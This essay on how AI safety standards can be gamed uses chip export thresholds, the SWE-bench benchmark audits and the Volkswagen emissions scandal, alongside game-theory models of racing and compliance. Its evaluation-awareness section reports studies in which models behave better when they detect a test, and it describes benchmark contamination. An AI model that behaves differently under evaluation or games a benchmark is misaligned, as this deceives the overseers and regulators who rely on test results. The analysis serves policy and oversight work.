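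Suppose a model needs 10 more points to pass. A week of safety work adds 1 point, and a week of practice on the test's own questions adds 5. The developer can earn the same certificate in ten weeks with a safer model or in two weeks with a model that is no safer than before. A regulator can make practice add fewer points or penalize it, and most of the remedies below do one or the other.

A company can exploit a measure by keeping the measured quantity just under a limit, which is usually legal and done openly. It can also train a model towards test questions the company has already seen. Or its product can behave differently when someone is testing it, in which case even new questions may give the wrong result.

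### Just under the limit

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, using two limits. The first was a processing score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. The second was a rate of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. Reuters' *Nvidia tweaks flagship H100 chip for export to China as H800* explains that the restriction applied only to chips that reached both limits. A designer could therefore avoid it by keeping a chip below either one.

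Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a processing score of 312 × 16 = 4,992, and it transfers data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. For China, Nvidia offered the A800, which has the same score but transfers data at 400 gigabytes per second. A month after the rule came out, Lee (2022) reported in *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls* that the A800 was already in production and that Chinese server makers were advertising it. Nvidia said the chip met the government's "clear test" and "cannot be programmed to exceed it". The second phrase closely follows the rule, which covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the forbidden rate, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). Nvidia later made a similar export version of its newer H100, called the H800.

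The slower connection was a tolerable drawback. It mattered because training a large model spreads the work over thousands of chips that must constantly exchange results, but the Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, using software that reduced the traffic between them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, concluded that chips outside the 2022 limits could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability". Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) therefore dropped the transfer rate, so that a score of 4,800 was enough to trigger the restriction. It also restricted data-centre chips scoring as little as 1,600 if their performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, was at least 5.92. Otherwise a buyer could have replaced one chip scoring 4,800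 with three scoring 1,600. Density separates efficient modern chips from old ones that need a lot of silicon to reach the same score.

The table applies the two rules to Nvidia's data-centre chips. The scores and densities follow from Nvidia's published specifications.

| Chip | Transfer rate (GB/s) | Processing score | Density | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Restricted | Restricted |
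| A800 | 400 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Not restricted | Restricted |
| H100 | 900 | about 15,800 | about 19 | Restricted | Restricted |
| H800 | about half the H100's | about 15,800 | about 19 | Not restricted | Restricted |
| H20 | 900 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Not restricted | Not restricted |

The A800 and H800 both score above 4,800, so removing the transfer-rate criterion was enough to catch them. The density threshold was aimed at the next workaround, although Export Compliance Daily reported officials as saying that it would capture those two chips.

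The bureau also introduced a lighter control for some chips just below the main limits. Exporters had to notify the government, which then had 25 days to decide whether to require a licence. This control started at a score of 2,400 for chips with a density of at least 1.6, and at 1,600 for those with a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368 with a density of 2.9, so it escaped the lighter control too, and the government had to impose a separate licence requirement in 2025.

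CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes Nvidia's chips as legally developed to fall below the thresholds. The speed of the workaround is more worrying for anyone who wants to regulate with numerical thresholds. The A800 was public within a month of the 2022 rule, and the revised rule took effect a year after that.

### Training computation as a limit

AI laws that set thresholds for training computation, such as the EU's at 10^25 operations, have the same weakness, though probably in a milder form. A common approximation for the number of operations needed to train a language model is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU's threshold. Training it on 17 trillion tokens would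 take about 1.02 × 10^25 operations and put it above the threshold, even though the two versions would be nearly indistinguishable in use.

A developer could trim its training run in this way, but the leading companies have little reason to. They want the most capable model they can build, and staying under a threshold far below the frontier would leave them with a weaker one. Nvidia, by contrast, could cut the transfer rate and keep most of what its customers were paying for. Threshold gaming is most attractive when reducing the measured quantity sacrifices little, so it is more of a concern with developers somewhat behind the frontier.

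Training computation becomes a less accurate proxy for capability over time, even if no developer trims it. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year, a developer could match this year's 2 × 10^25-operation model next year with about 7 × 10^24 operations. Developers can also distil a small model from a large one, or let a model spend more computation on each answer, which doesn't count as training.

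The chip rules suggest ways to make computation thresholds harder to evade. CSET notes that regulators calculate a chip's score at the highest level of integration, up to a whole circuit board, so a manufacturer can't avoid the rules by mounting several small chips together. A computation threshold can likewise count every stage of training and the production of artificial training data. The EU's AI Act also lets the Commission classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds, including its capabilities. The threshold therefore helps regulators decide which developers to look at first, but it is a poor measure of whether a model is dangerous and an even worse measure of whether it is safe.

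### Training towards a known test

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, was for a time the standard measure of how well AI models write software. Each problem gives the model a description of a bug in a real open-source project and the code from before the bug was fixed. The model passes if its own fix satisfies tests it cannot see. OpenAI tracks programming skill under its Preparedness Framework, so it had reason to want a good measure. It had three experts review each of 1,699 candidate problems before publishing the 500 in August 2024.

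In February 2026 OpenAI abandoned the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Its paper *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems, or 27.6% of the set, that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the audited problems, mostly tests that rejected correct answers. In one case the hidden tests required a function named "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned, so a programmer could have fixed the bug correctly and still failed.

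The 59.4% figure covers only the 138 problems that a good model often failed, so it is weak evidence about the other 362. Still, it amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the whole test. A model that solved everything else and none of these would score about 84%. The best published score was then 80.9%, which left room for only about three points of honest improvement.

A model could solve more problems if it had already seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it used information from the software's release notes to supply a detail missing from the problem description. OpenAI then had another model, GPT-5, question three models from different companies (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) about every problem, with up to 15 rounds of prompting for each. All three could reproduce some of the original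 repairs or problem texts, and Gemini did so for one problem when given only its identification number. OpenAI published examples but did not say what share of the 500 problems each model had seen.

None of this proves cheating, because the problems and their solutions were on the public internet, where developers collect training data, and a company could have trained on them unintentionally. But people who use the scores can't tell whether it was deliberate, and either way the score overstates how well the model would do on new work.

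OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, and later in 2026 audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by researchers judged 200 tasks (27.4% of the 731) to be broken, while human engineers counted 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The Decoder notes that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test from its coding index in mid-June.

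The best models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The engineers judged only 65.9% of the tasks sound, so a model that scored 80.3% must have passed broken tasks making up at least 14% of the benchmark. Some of these had tests so weak that an incomplete repair could pass. The engineers named this as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, which is too little to explain the full 14%. The models may have passed the other broken tasks by guessing the unstated requirements or having memorized them.

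Both benchmarks measure skill, whereas a safety standard would more often reward a model for refusing a request or failing a dangerous task. A developer can still prepare for the test in the same way, by training a model to refuse the particular questions on a list. The available lists also look easy to learn. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that the usual sets for testing safeguards contain only 100 to 500 harmful requests, mostly short, repetitive and in English. They link this narrowness to the success of simple attacks, such as translating a forbidden request into another language or putting it in the past tense.

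Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty even when nobody games them. A model that refuses all 150 requests in a set could still have a true failure rate as high as about 2%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a person who tried 100 comparable requests would have an 87% chance of getting at least one answer. Beyer and colleagues add that real requests differ from those in the test sets, which increases the uncertainty.

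### Behaving differently under test

From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected the official emissions test. In that test, a car follows a fixed schedule of speeds on rollers in a laboratory, and nobody turns the steering wheel. The software monitored the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. When these indicated a test, it ran the emission controls fully. On the road it reduced them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's September 2015 notice of violation.

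Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference without seeing the software. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit, had commissioned them to test diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments. One Volkswagen exceeded the limit by 15 to 35 times and another by 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Yet both Volkswagens passed in the California air regulator's laboratory. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update, but the regulator tested again and still found high emissions. The company admitted the truth only when American officials made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesels without an explanation.

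Keeping the test's speed schedule secret would probably not have helped much, because the software could still have detected that the car was on rollers with its steering wheel fixed. Exposing the cheating required people the company didn't control to measure emissions in normal driving, and then a regulator that could withhold approval to sell the cars.

AI models can similarly behave differently in tests than in use, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Test scenarios often look artificial. One may contain an oddly convenient chance to misbehave, or a company whose files all concern one secret. A developer that repeatedly trains a model on such scenarios and rewards good conduct may produce a model that behaves well everywhere, or one that behaves well only when a situation resembles a test. Either model would pass the tests, and the developer might not know which it had.

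In a 2025 study, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, trained two OpenAI models to avoid covert actions, such as withholding relevant information from a user. The models then took far fewer covert actions in tests, but their written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. When the researchers edited the reasoning, covert actions became more common if they removed such mentions and less common if they added them. So at least part of the good behaviour depended on cues that might be missing in real use, although the researchers could not tell how large that part would be outside the laboratory.

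The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a general problem in which models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Most evidence of this kind comes from what models write while working on a task. A model's behaviour could also depend on test cues that never appear in its written reasoning, so counting how often models mention being tested may underestimate how much testing changes their behaviour.

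The Volkswagen case differs from OpenAI's in intent. Volkswagen's engineers wrote code to recognise the test, whereas nobody at OpenAI needed to write such code, and the company helped to discover and publish the problem. A dishonest developer could deliberately train a model to recognise a regulator's test, and from outside that model might look exactly like one that learned to do so by accident. Investigators would need training records and internal messages to tell the two apart.

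In an intermediate case, a developer learns that its model behaves better under test and reports the flattering result without disclosing this. A sensible standard would require developers to look for evaluation awareness and report what they find, whatever caused it, and would reserve the heaviest penalties for those who create or conceal it. The model poses the same risk to the public in all these cases, so a developer should not pass the standard by proving that the behavior was unintended.

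### What the remedies cost

Regulators can keep test questions unpublished and replace them often. This works well against memorised answers, but it is expensive. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails on fewer than one request in a thousand, an evaluator needs about 3,000 requests without a failure. Replacing the set every three months would take 12,000 requests a year, many of them written by experts in biology or computer security. OpenAI, which recommends privately written tests, calls them resource-intensive. Each use also risks exposing the questions, because a developer that runs a test on its own servers can record them.

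Keeping test questions secret also makes mistakes in them harder to find. If only the regulator had been able to see the SWE-bench problems, a developer whose correct answers were marked wrong would have struggled to prove it. The obvious compromise is to keep only the current questions secret, have several outside experts check them in confidence, and publish the method and a sample of old questions. Fresh questions help much less with evaluation awareness, because a model can still recognize a new question as a test.

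An independent evaluator with deep access can go further by examining a version of the model without its outer filters, reading its reasoning, checking the training data for test questions and repeating experiments like Apollo's. It could also ask for every test result, since a developer left to itself could report only the favorable ones. A model with a 30% chance of passing a noisy test has a 97% chance of passing at least once in ten tries. But this access exposes trade secrets and creates another place from which someone could steal the model. Few people have the skills to do this work, and an evaluator paid by the developer may be lenient for fear of losing a client. An inspector also cannot expect to find the equivalent of Volkswagen's code, because whatever makes a model respond to test cues is spread across billions of parameters, which researchers can so far interpret only in part.

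Monitoring after release is the nearest thing to a road test. A developer or regulator can compare the model's behaviour in real use with its behaviour in tests, and a large gap is a warning even if nobody can explain it. But users are already exposed by then, and someone has to look at what they do with the model. Volkswagen's cars were on the road for years before the company admitted cheating on emissions tests. A delay like that is tolerable for harms that build up slowly and can be stopped, but much less so for help with a biological weapon, where a single failure could be disastrous. Monitoring also isn't possible when people run an open-weight model on their own computers.

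Finally, the law can impose a broad duty and let courts decide afterwards whether the developer met it. American law did this for cars by banning "defeat devices", equipment that weakens emission controls in normal driving, as well as setting emission limits. Volkswagen therefore could not defend itself by pointing out that its cars had passed the tests. It pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017 and paid a $2.8 billion penalty, on top of much larger civil settlements. In the 10-point test example, a similar penalty would discourage the developer from taking the two-week route if it thought it had a fair chance of being caught.

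Honest companies don't know in advance what will satisfy a broad duty, and the chip rules show how strongly companies want certainty. The 2022 version included a catch-all for any other listed item that met or exceeded the performance limits. Companies objected that they might be unable to apply it, and in 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced it with nine specific categories. Yet companies also complained that the rules were too complex for all but a few specialists, as tends to happen when a regulator closes loopholes one at a time. The bureau also made one part of the rules rely more on judgement. Whether a chip counts as a data-centre product now depends partly on whether its maker "designed or marketed" it as one.

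A mixture of the two seems right for frontier AI. Numerical limits and known tests can settle ordinary cases with little effort, and a general duty not to defeat the purpose of the test can cover the rest. But that duty deters only companies that a court can reach and that have something to lose, and a fine cannot reverse a catastrophe. Rival states may have no court that both accept.

### Who holds the questions

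Secret tests work best when everyone trusts the examiner, but rivals lack that trust. Even a friendly arrangement can cause suspicion. Epoch AI, a research organisation, created a difficult mathematics test called FrontierMath with funding from OpenAI, which had access to most of the problems and solutions. Many people, including some of the mathematicians who wrote problems, learned of this only after OpenAI announced an impressive score in December 2024. The score then lost some of its authority, even without evidence of cheating. Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems and that Epoch was holding back a separate set, but acknowledged that it should have been more open.

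The suspicion would be far greater between the United States and China. If an American institute holds the test questions, Chinese officials will ask whether American developers have seen them and whether the institute chose them to make Chinese models fail. They have some grounds for asking, because when the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published a critical evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, the US commerce secretary presented it as proof of American dominance. American officials would have the same doubts about a Chinese examiner. Both governments would also hesitate to share the most important questions, because a good test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack or a pathogen reveals what the examiner knows about them.

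Suppose instead that each side writes half of the questions. A developer might have seen its own government's half, so only the rival's half would be a reliable test, and the rival has a reason to make that half unfair. Before the test, the two sides could publish a digital fingerprint of the questions, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text, and then reveal the questions afterwards. Everyone could then confirm that nobody had changed them and judge whether they were fair. But the fingerprint can't show that nobody leaked the questions before the test, and the questions can't be reused once they are revealed. Revealing questions about biological weapons would also be reckless.

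A neutral body could keep the test questions secret, if both sides could agree on its staff and on where it keeps its computers. But it would still need access to models that neither government wants to hand over. Rivals may find it easier to begin with tests whose questions can safely be public and are too numerous or varied to memorise. One such test could check whether a model resists a wide range of attempts to persuade it to drop its safeguards on harmless stand-in topics. These tests would measure the most serious dangers only indirectly, so passing them would be weaker evidence of safety than passing secret tests of those dangers.

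## Whether it pays to comply when a rival does not

Suppose two rivals, which may be companies or states, each decide whether to comply with a safety standard. Compliance takes time and money. If both comply, each gets 3 points, and if neither does, each gets 1. If only one complies, it falls behind and gets 0, while its rival pulls ahead and gets 4.

Each side does better by not complying, whatever the other does. Not complying earns 4 instead of 3 if the rival complies, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival does not. Both sides therefore choose not to comply and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both complied. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If it describes frontier AI, signing a standard gives little assurance of compliance, because the signatory still gains by not complying.

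These payoffs leave out any danger the rivals share. Suppose that if one or both sides defect, there is a 20% chance of a disaster in which each side loses 10 points. Each side then has an expected loss of 2 points in every outcome except mutual compliance.

| Own choice | Payoff if the rival complies | Payoff if the rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| Comply, no shared danger | 3 | 0 |
| Defect, no shared danger | 4 | 1 |
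| Comply, shared danger | 3 | −2 |
| Defect, shared danger | 2 | −1 |

With the shared danger included, complying is best if the rival complies, but defecting is still best if the rival defects. If p is the probability that the rival complies, complying earns 3p − 2(1 − p) on average and defecting earns 2p − (1 − p), so complying is better when p is above one half.

That threshold depends on the size of the danger. If d is the expected loss from the disaster and p is the chance that the rival complies, a side should comply when p is greater than 1/d. A 50% chance of the same disaster makes d equal to 5, so a side should comply even if it sees only a 25% chance that its rival will. A 5% chance makes d equal to 0.5, so a side should not comply even if it is certain that its rival will. The game is a prisoner's dilemma again whenever the chance of disaster is below 10%.

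Two governments could therefore agree about everything else and still choose differently, because one puts the chance of disaster at 5% and the other at 20%. The more worried government also has to consider what its rival believes. If it thinks the rival puts the chance at only 5%, it should expect the rival to defect, and its own best reply is then to defect too.

Penalties for defecting could help in either game. Assurance, meaning evidence that the rival will comply, helps only when both sides fear the disaster enough, but in that case it can work without any penalty.

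### Trading safety for speed

A developer can often comply in part. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice in a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins.

The winner's AI works as intended with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards the rival. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

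Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If all n teams choose the same safety level s, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth e × s more to it than losing. But the cut also makes disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and the loss are equal at s = μ/(en), and if that figure exceeds 1, teams choose full safety. With five teams, full enmity and μ = 2, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%.

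The table gives the chance of disaster under the model's three assumptions about what teams know, with μ = 2 throughout.

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 45% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams neglect safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

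Knowing other teams' capabilities also makes the race more dangerous. When every team's capability is public, the leading team's safety level equals its lead divided by the level of enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1. With full enmity (1) and a lead of 0.3, its safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. At that level, the second team would have to abandon all precautions to win, so it has nothing to gain by trying.

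Armstrong and colleagues' assumptions imply what would happen if the leader kept to full safety whatever its rival did, a case they do not consider. A rival 0.3 behind could win with a safety level just under 0.7. The chance of disaster would fall from 70% to about 30%, because the rival would no longer need to cut safety so deeply. In this example, compliance would make the world safer even though the rival defects, but the leader would lose the race and its payoff would drop from 0.3 to 0.

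### What later models changed

In some later models, unsafe players endanger only themselves. In *To regulate or not* (2019), players who ignore safety move faster but risk a setback that wipes out their gains. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a similar game for people and language models. The unsafe choice always yields more within a round, but each one raises the risk of a setback at the end, which only the winner faces. Players in these games have a selfish reason to be careful even when nobody else is. These models fit a failed product or a lawsuit better than a pandemic, which would also harm others.

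*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) reaches a bleaker result for disasters that everyone suffers. In Tan's model, a catastrophe harms the developer that deploys first and the one that comes second equally, so the harm cancels out when they decide whether to wait. The same happens in the two-party game once the rival has defected: both remaining payoffs include the loss of 2, so defecting is better by 1 point however large the loss. Tan calls the conditions under which developers deploy despite a negative expected value the "suicide region", and finds that it grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

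This result assumes that the race is already under way, that the rival will keep accelerating and that second place is worth almost nothing. Tan contrasts it with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the two sides choose before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable if the expected harm from AI that does not behave as its makers intended exceeds the advantage of being first. A larger danger can therefore restrain the two sides only if each thinks it can still influence the other.

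*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can watch each other and change their development speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' top speed. Neither firm faces any risk while the more advanced one stays within what safety knowledge can handle, but beyond that point a disaster can permanently end both firms' profits. The firms can race, or they can "pace" by advancing no faster than safety knowledge does.

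Suppose that each firm's profits grow by 4% a year when both race and by 2% when both pace. Racing together is then better for both firms unless its effective risk of disaster exceeds 2% a year. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is the only stable outcome when the risk is low and is not stable when the risk is high. At intermediate levels of risk, both racing and pacing can be stable, so two firms that would both prefer to pace may still race because each expects the other to, as in the two-party assurance problem. Faster progress in safety makes pacing easier to sustain but doesn't rule out racing.

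Their model and the earlier one reach different conclusions about information because only theirs lets rivals respond to each other. In their model, pacing becomes harder if firms can hide new capabilities for a while before deploying them, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams choose once and cannot respond, so learning that the race is close only makes them cut corners. Disclosure is therefore more likely to support a standard if it is continuous and fast enough for others to act on. A single announcement that a rival has nearly caught up could do harm.

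### What one refusal spoils

A standard can have several goals, and one rival's refusal damages some of them much more than others. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that public goods differ in how people's contributions combine. If each landowner on an island builds part of a sea wall, the lowest part determines whether the island floods, so flood protection is a weakest-link goal. Cutting air pollution is an additive goal, since every reduction counts. Finding a cure is a best-shot goal, because one success can serve everybody.

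Suppose three developers put 5, 5 and 2 units of effort into safety. A standard raises the first two to 9 each, but the third refuses it. If safety depends on the lowest effort (a weakest-link goal), it stays at 2. If it depends on the total (an additive goal), it rises from 12 to 20, and if it depends on the highest effort (a best-shot goal), it rises from 5 to 9.

Misuse is a weakest-link problem when one capable model without safeguards is enough, as it may be for someone who wants help with a biological weapon. The compliers' safeguards then only delay the misuse. Other misuse is more opportunistic. A petty fraudster may use whichever assistant is already on his phone and give up if it refuses, so safeguards on the most popular products help even if some developers have none.

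The total risk of AI accidents is mostly the sum of the risks from each developer's systems. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes misuse from misalignment, in which a system pursues goals that its developers did not intend. A developer that prevents misalignment in its own systems removes its share of the danger, whatever others do.

This remains true even if a single accident would be a disaster for everyone. Suppose that five developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing one, so the chance of at least one accident is 9.6%. If four of them comply and cut their risk to 0.5%, the overall chance falls to 3.9%. If the fifth is reckless and has a 20% chance, the same effort lowers the overall chance only from 26.2% to 21.6%. Partial adoption still helps, but most of the remaining danger comes from the developer that does not comply.

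Keeping dangerous models out of thieves' hands is a weakest-link goal, because if several developers have equally dangerous models, a thief can target the least secure. But a developer that protects its model's parameters, or weights, from theft also protects its own lead, including against a rival that refuses the standard. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) puts AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where the top level means withstanding priority operations by well-resourced states. A company that fears its rivals has reason to improve on that even if they don't promise to do the same.

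Safety research is the clearest best-shot goal, because one laboratory can discover a better way to control a model and publish it for anyone to use, including outsiders. But outsiders may choose not to use it, so sharing the research does not guarantee that its benefits spread. Competition can also keep the findings private. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would encourage secrecy and make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research.

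The best choice in the two-party game can depend on how the dangers combine. The chance of disaster was 20% whether one side defected or both, which treats safety as a weakest-link goal. If each defector instead adds an independent 20% chance, the chance when both defect is 36%, and each side gets 1 − 3.6 = −2.6. A side that complies while its rival defects gets −2, so complying is now the better choice whatever the rival does.

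With a loss of 10, this happens whenever the second defector adds more than 10 percentage points to the risk. People who argue that their country may as well race because its rival will race anyway therefore assume that a second racer adds little danger. That assumption is plausible for misuse of a capability that the rival is about to publish, but much less plausible for accidents.

### The case for racing

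Supporters of racing believe that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best humans at every kind of mental work, may be able to dominate all the others. If so, a country that complies while its rival does not could lose permanently. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme for AGI modelled on the Manhattan Project. Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" (Abiri 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*).

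Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, set out three further arguments for it. AGI could cure diseases and make people richer, and delay would postpone those benefits. Researchers may need more capable models to learn how to make such models safe. And if AI begins to speed up AI research, a small lead could quickly become a large one. A government that accepts these arguments may tolerate great danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that officials could come to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed worse.

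The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that the rival will race whatever anyone else does. Chinese leaders do use the language of competition. Xi Jinping told officials in 2018 to occupy the high ground in core AI technologies, though in April 2025 he also warned of unprecedented risks. China's 2023 rules for generative AI dropped a proposed licensing requirement, which Abiri treats as a sign that Beijing, too, was loosening its rules to compete. But the rules kept security assessments and mandatory algorithm filings. They mostly concern content, so they don't show that China would accept a frontier safety standard, but they are evidence that it doesn't reject every restraint.

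### Whether defection always pays

In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) gives both sides of this argument little reason for hope. He argues that AI development meets five conditions that together trap people in an outcome nobody wants: there are several independent actors, their choices harm others, each gains by defecting whatever the others do, all would be better off if everyone showed restraint, and there is no way to enforce that restraint. He also finds AI harder to control than nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, partly because more actors can enter the field and the same systems have civilian and military uses.

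Dasdan's claim that a developer always does better by defecting is hard to reconcile with his reason for thinking that everyone would prefer restraint. He argues that even the likely winner loses from a race, because a hurried system would endanger winner and loser alike, making the expected value of winning negative. But that loss should also count when a developer considers defecting against a rival that complies. If mutual compliance is worth 3 and winning is worth less than 0, the developer does worse by defecting. The game is then no longer a prisoner's dilemma, and Dasdan's own proof allows restraint to be stable.

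Dasdan acknowledges that developers may discount the catastrophe, in which case they would still have reason to defect. His pessimism then depends on developers' beliefs, which can change. His main historical test, the rapid growth of drone warfare between Russia and Ukraine, is weak evidence here because the two countries were already at war and each additional drone helped the side that used it without risking a disaster for both. He names evidence that would count against his view, including a verifiable voluntary pause of at least a year by the major developers.

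### Whether restraint is the better bet

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept most of the assumptions behind racing but still argue that it is against a country's own interests. If AI advances twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. Testing a model for danger also achieves little if competition prevents its developer from stopping. Laws and treaties take time to negotiate, and faster AI may do little to shorten that time.

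They make the argument by changing the payoffs in a two-party game, and stress that only the order of the payoffs matters. They start with a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual racing is worth 2 to each side, then reduce that to 1 because of the dangers. They lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, since a leader may not be able to dominate rivals that can steal its models or sabotage its data centres. Finally, they raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because cooperation can reduce the dangers further.

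The argument depends on that last change. Without it, a country gets 3 against a restrained rival whether it races or not, and against a racing rival it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. The increase to 5 assumes that rivals can cooperate effectively, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not address how likely this is.

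They also take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, because they consider such certainty unrealistic. But with their final payoffs, racing is the better choice for any country that thinks its rival has less than a one-in-three chance of holding back. Their stronger point is that a country lowers that chance by racing, because it persuades the rival that it has to race too.

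In 2025 they saw no real race to AGI yet, citing low government investment, the movement of researchers between laboratories and countries, and the release of open-weight models. The heads of the leading American companies have since spoken as though they were in a race. Fudenberg and Koh note that Dario Amodei called in September 2026 for slowing frontier development, and that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. This suggests these companies might slow down together, but it is much weaker evidence that the American and Chinese governments would.

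### What a delay costs

Abiri challenges the case for deregulation more directly, arguing that leads in AI don't last, that regulation need not slow innovation, and that racing without safeguards makes a country less secure. His main evidence that leads don't last is that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. If rivals catch up that quickly, a country gains little by giving up safety for speed. But such quick catch-up also weakens the case for a standard that not everyone adopts, because the compliers' safeguards gain less time before rivals reach the same level.

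Abiri is less convincing when he argues that good rules often help innovation by reducing uncertainty, because much of the research he relies on concerns environmental rules. One review he cites found that these rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. But car makers and power companies can adapt over many years, whereas a few months may matter to an AI developer. Even if the average effect across an industry is small, regulation could still seriously delay the leading company.

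How much of its lead a developer loses by complying depends on what the standard delays. Suppose a developer is six months ahead of a rival that does not comply. If the standard holds back each release by a month for testing, while work on the next model continues, the lead in released models shrinks to five months and stays there. If the standard slows development itself by 10% and the rival keeps its pace, the rival catches up after five years. It catches up after one year if the standard halves the speed of development.

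## How far behind the outsiders are and what their open models release

If a developer complies with a standard and its rivals do not, it stays ahead only if compliance delays it by less than its lead. If the delay is longer, an outsider will have the most capable model and no obligation to handle it carefully. The lead also limits how long adopters can keep a dangerous capability from the public, because an outsider that develops the same capability may publish its model for anyone to download. This can happen long before the outsider has the most capable model.

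### Slowing down by as much as the lead

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) proposed that AI companies slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. He argued that unless China also slowed down, democracies could do so only by the length of their lead, because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead.

Suppose the leader is four months ahead and the follower's pace is fixed. The follower catches up in eight months if the leader slows to half speed, and in 16 months if the leader slows only to three-quarter speed.

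In both cases the leader ends up exactly four months behind where it would have been at full speed. A gentler slowdown spreads those four months over a longer period but doesn't add to them. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, and a four-month lead cannot provide that much time if the follower's pace is fixed. He therefore wants a bigger lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the measures he backs: restrictions on chips, stronger protection against the theft of models, and action against unauthorised distillation.

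Amodei's company competes with the Chinese developers these measures would hold back, which is a reason to check his reasoning but not to dismiss it. The arithmetic is sound, but the assumption that the follower keeps its pace is much more doubtful.

### A follower that learns from the leader

To distil a stronger model, a developer sends it many questions, records the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This is cheaper than working out good answers from scratch, but it can teach the developer's model only what the stronger one can already do. If the strongest models improve more slowly, there is less to copy, so developers who rely on distillation will probably slow down too.

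The table shows how much this could matter when the lead is four months. In the right-hand column, half of the follower's pace depends on the leader's, so if the leader slows to half speed, the follower slows to three-quarters speed.

| Leader's speed | Caught after, if the follower's pace is fixed | Caught after, if half its pace depends on the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 4 months | 8 months |
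| Half | 8 months | 16 months |
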